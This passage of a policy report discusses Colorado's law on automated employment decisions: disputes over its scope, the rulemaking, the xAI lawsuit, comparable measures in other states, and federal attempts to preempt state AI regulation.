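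Lawyers disagree about how much the law protects people who already have jobs. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it as covering only hiring, whereas Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, reads it as also covering promotion, pay and discipline. The law's reference to employment that "creates or may create" an employment relationship suggests hiring, but the law also mentions employees and compensation. It excludes routine scheduling and workflow management that do not materially influence employment decisions, so it will probably do little about the bossware that concerned Scherer.

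Weiser's department can settle some of this by rule. It filed draft rules on 11 August (Colorado Attorney General, 2026) and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final. The department had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

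The xAI case was still open in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the April order allowed xAI to amend its complaint after the state replaced the law or issued final rules. Much of the original complaint may now be moot because it challenged provisions that the new law drops.

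### Other states

Few states passed laws like Colorado's first one. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, a similar bill on high-risk AI, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. Connecticut's SB 2 passed the state Senate in 2024 and 2025 but did not pass the House either time. The Colorado coalition thought that some of Colorado's exemptions came from SB 2 and made little sense in a law that covered far fewer uses of AI. Connecticut has since enacted the CART Act, which from October 2026 requires employers to say in mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part, according to Mills.

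California's legislature passed a bill, SB 7, that came closer to what Scherer wanted for workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and stopped them from relying on software alone to discipline or fire people. The state has acted through regulations instead. Its civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring tools. Its privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's new law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which is close to the test the Colorado coalition feared. An employer whose managers give real thought to a software ranking might owe applicants a notice in Colorado but nothing under California's privacy rules.

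### Federal preemption

Differences like this are the main argument for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A company that hires nationwide would rather comply with one definition than fifty, and under a single federal law an applicant's rights would not depend on where they live. Weiser, who defends Colorado's laws in court, called state regulation a "second best strategy" to national leadership. Scherer's 2016 proposal also relied on Congress.

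In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulations. CDT, where Scherer worked at the time, opposed it. The moratorium would have set no federal standard for automated decisions to replace the state rules, whereas AIDA would have created a federal regulator. The agencies that enforce job discrimination law were also withdrawing their guidance on AI, so job applicants would have lost new state protections as federal ones weakened. Polis supported the moratorium. Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill in July 2025.

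The Trump administration has since tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over these laws, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for national legislation. In the summer the Federal Trade Commission questioned state AI laws in a proposed policy statement (McDermott, *Colorado narrows its AI law*, 2026). Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that the administration's proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

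None of these measures preempts state law by itself. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state statute, and a policy statement mainly explains to companies and courts how an agency interprets the law. Only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that Colorado's law conflicts with federal law could displace it. The measures still put pressure on states, because a state may narrow its law to avoid a lawsuit, and Colorado repealed its duty of care within five weeks of being sued.
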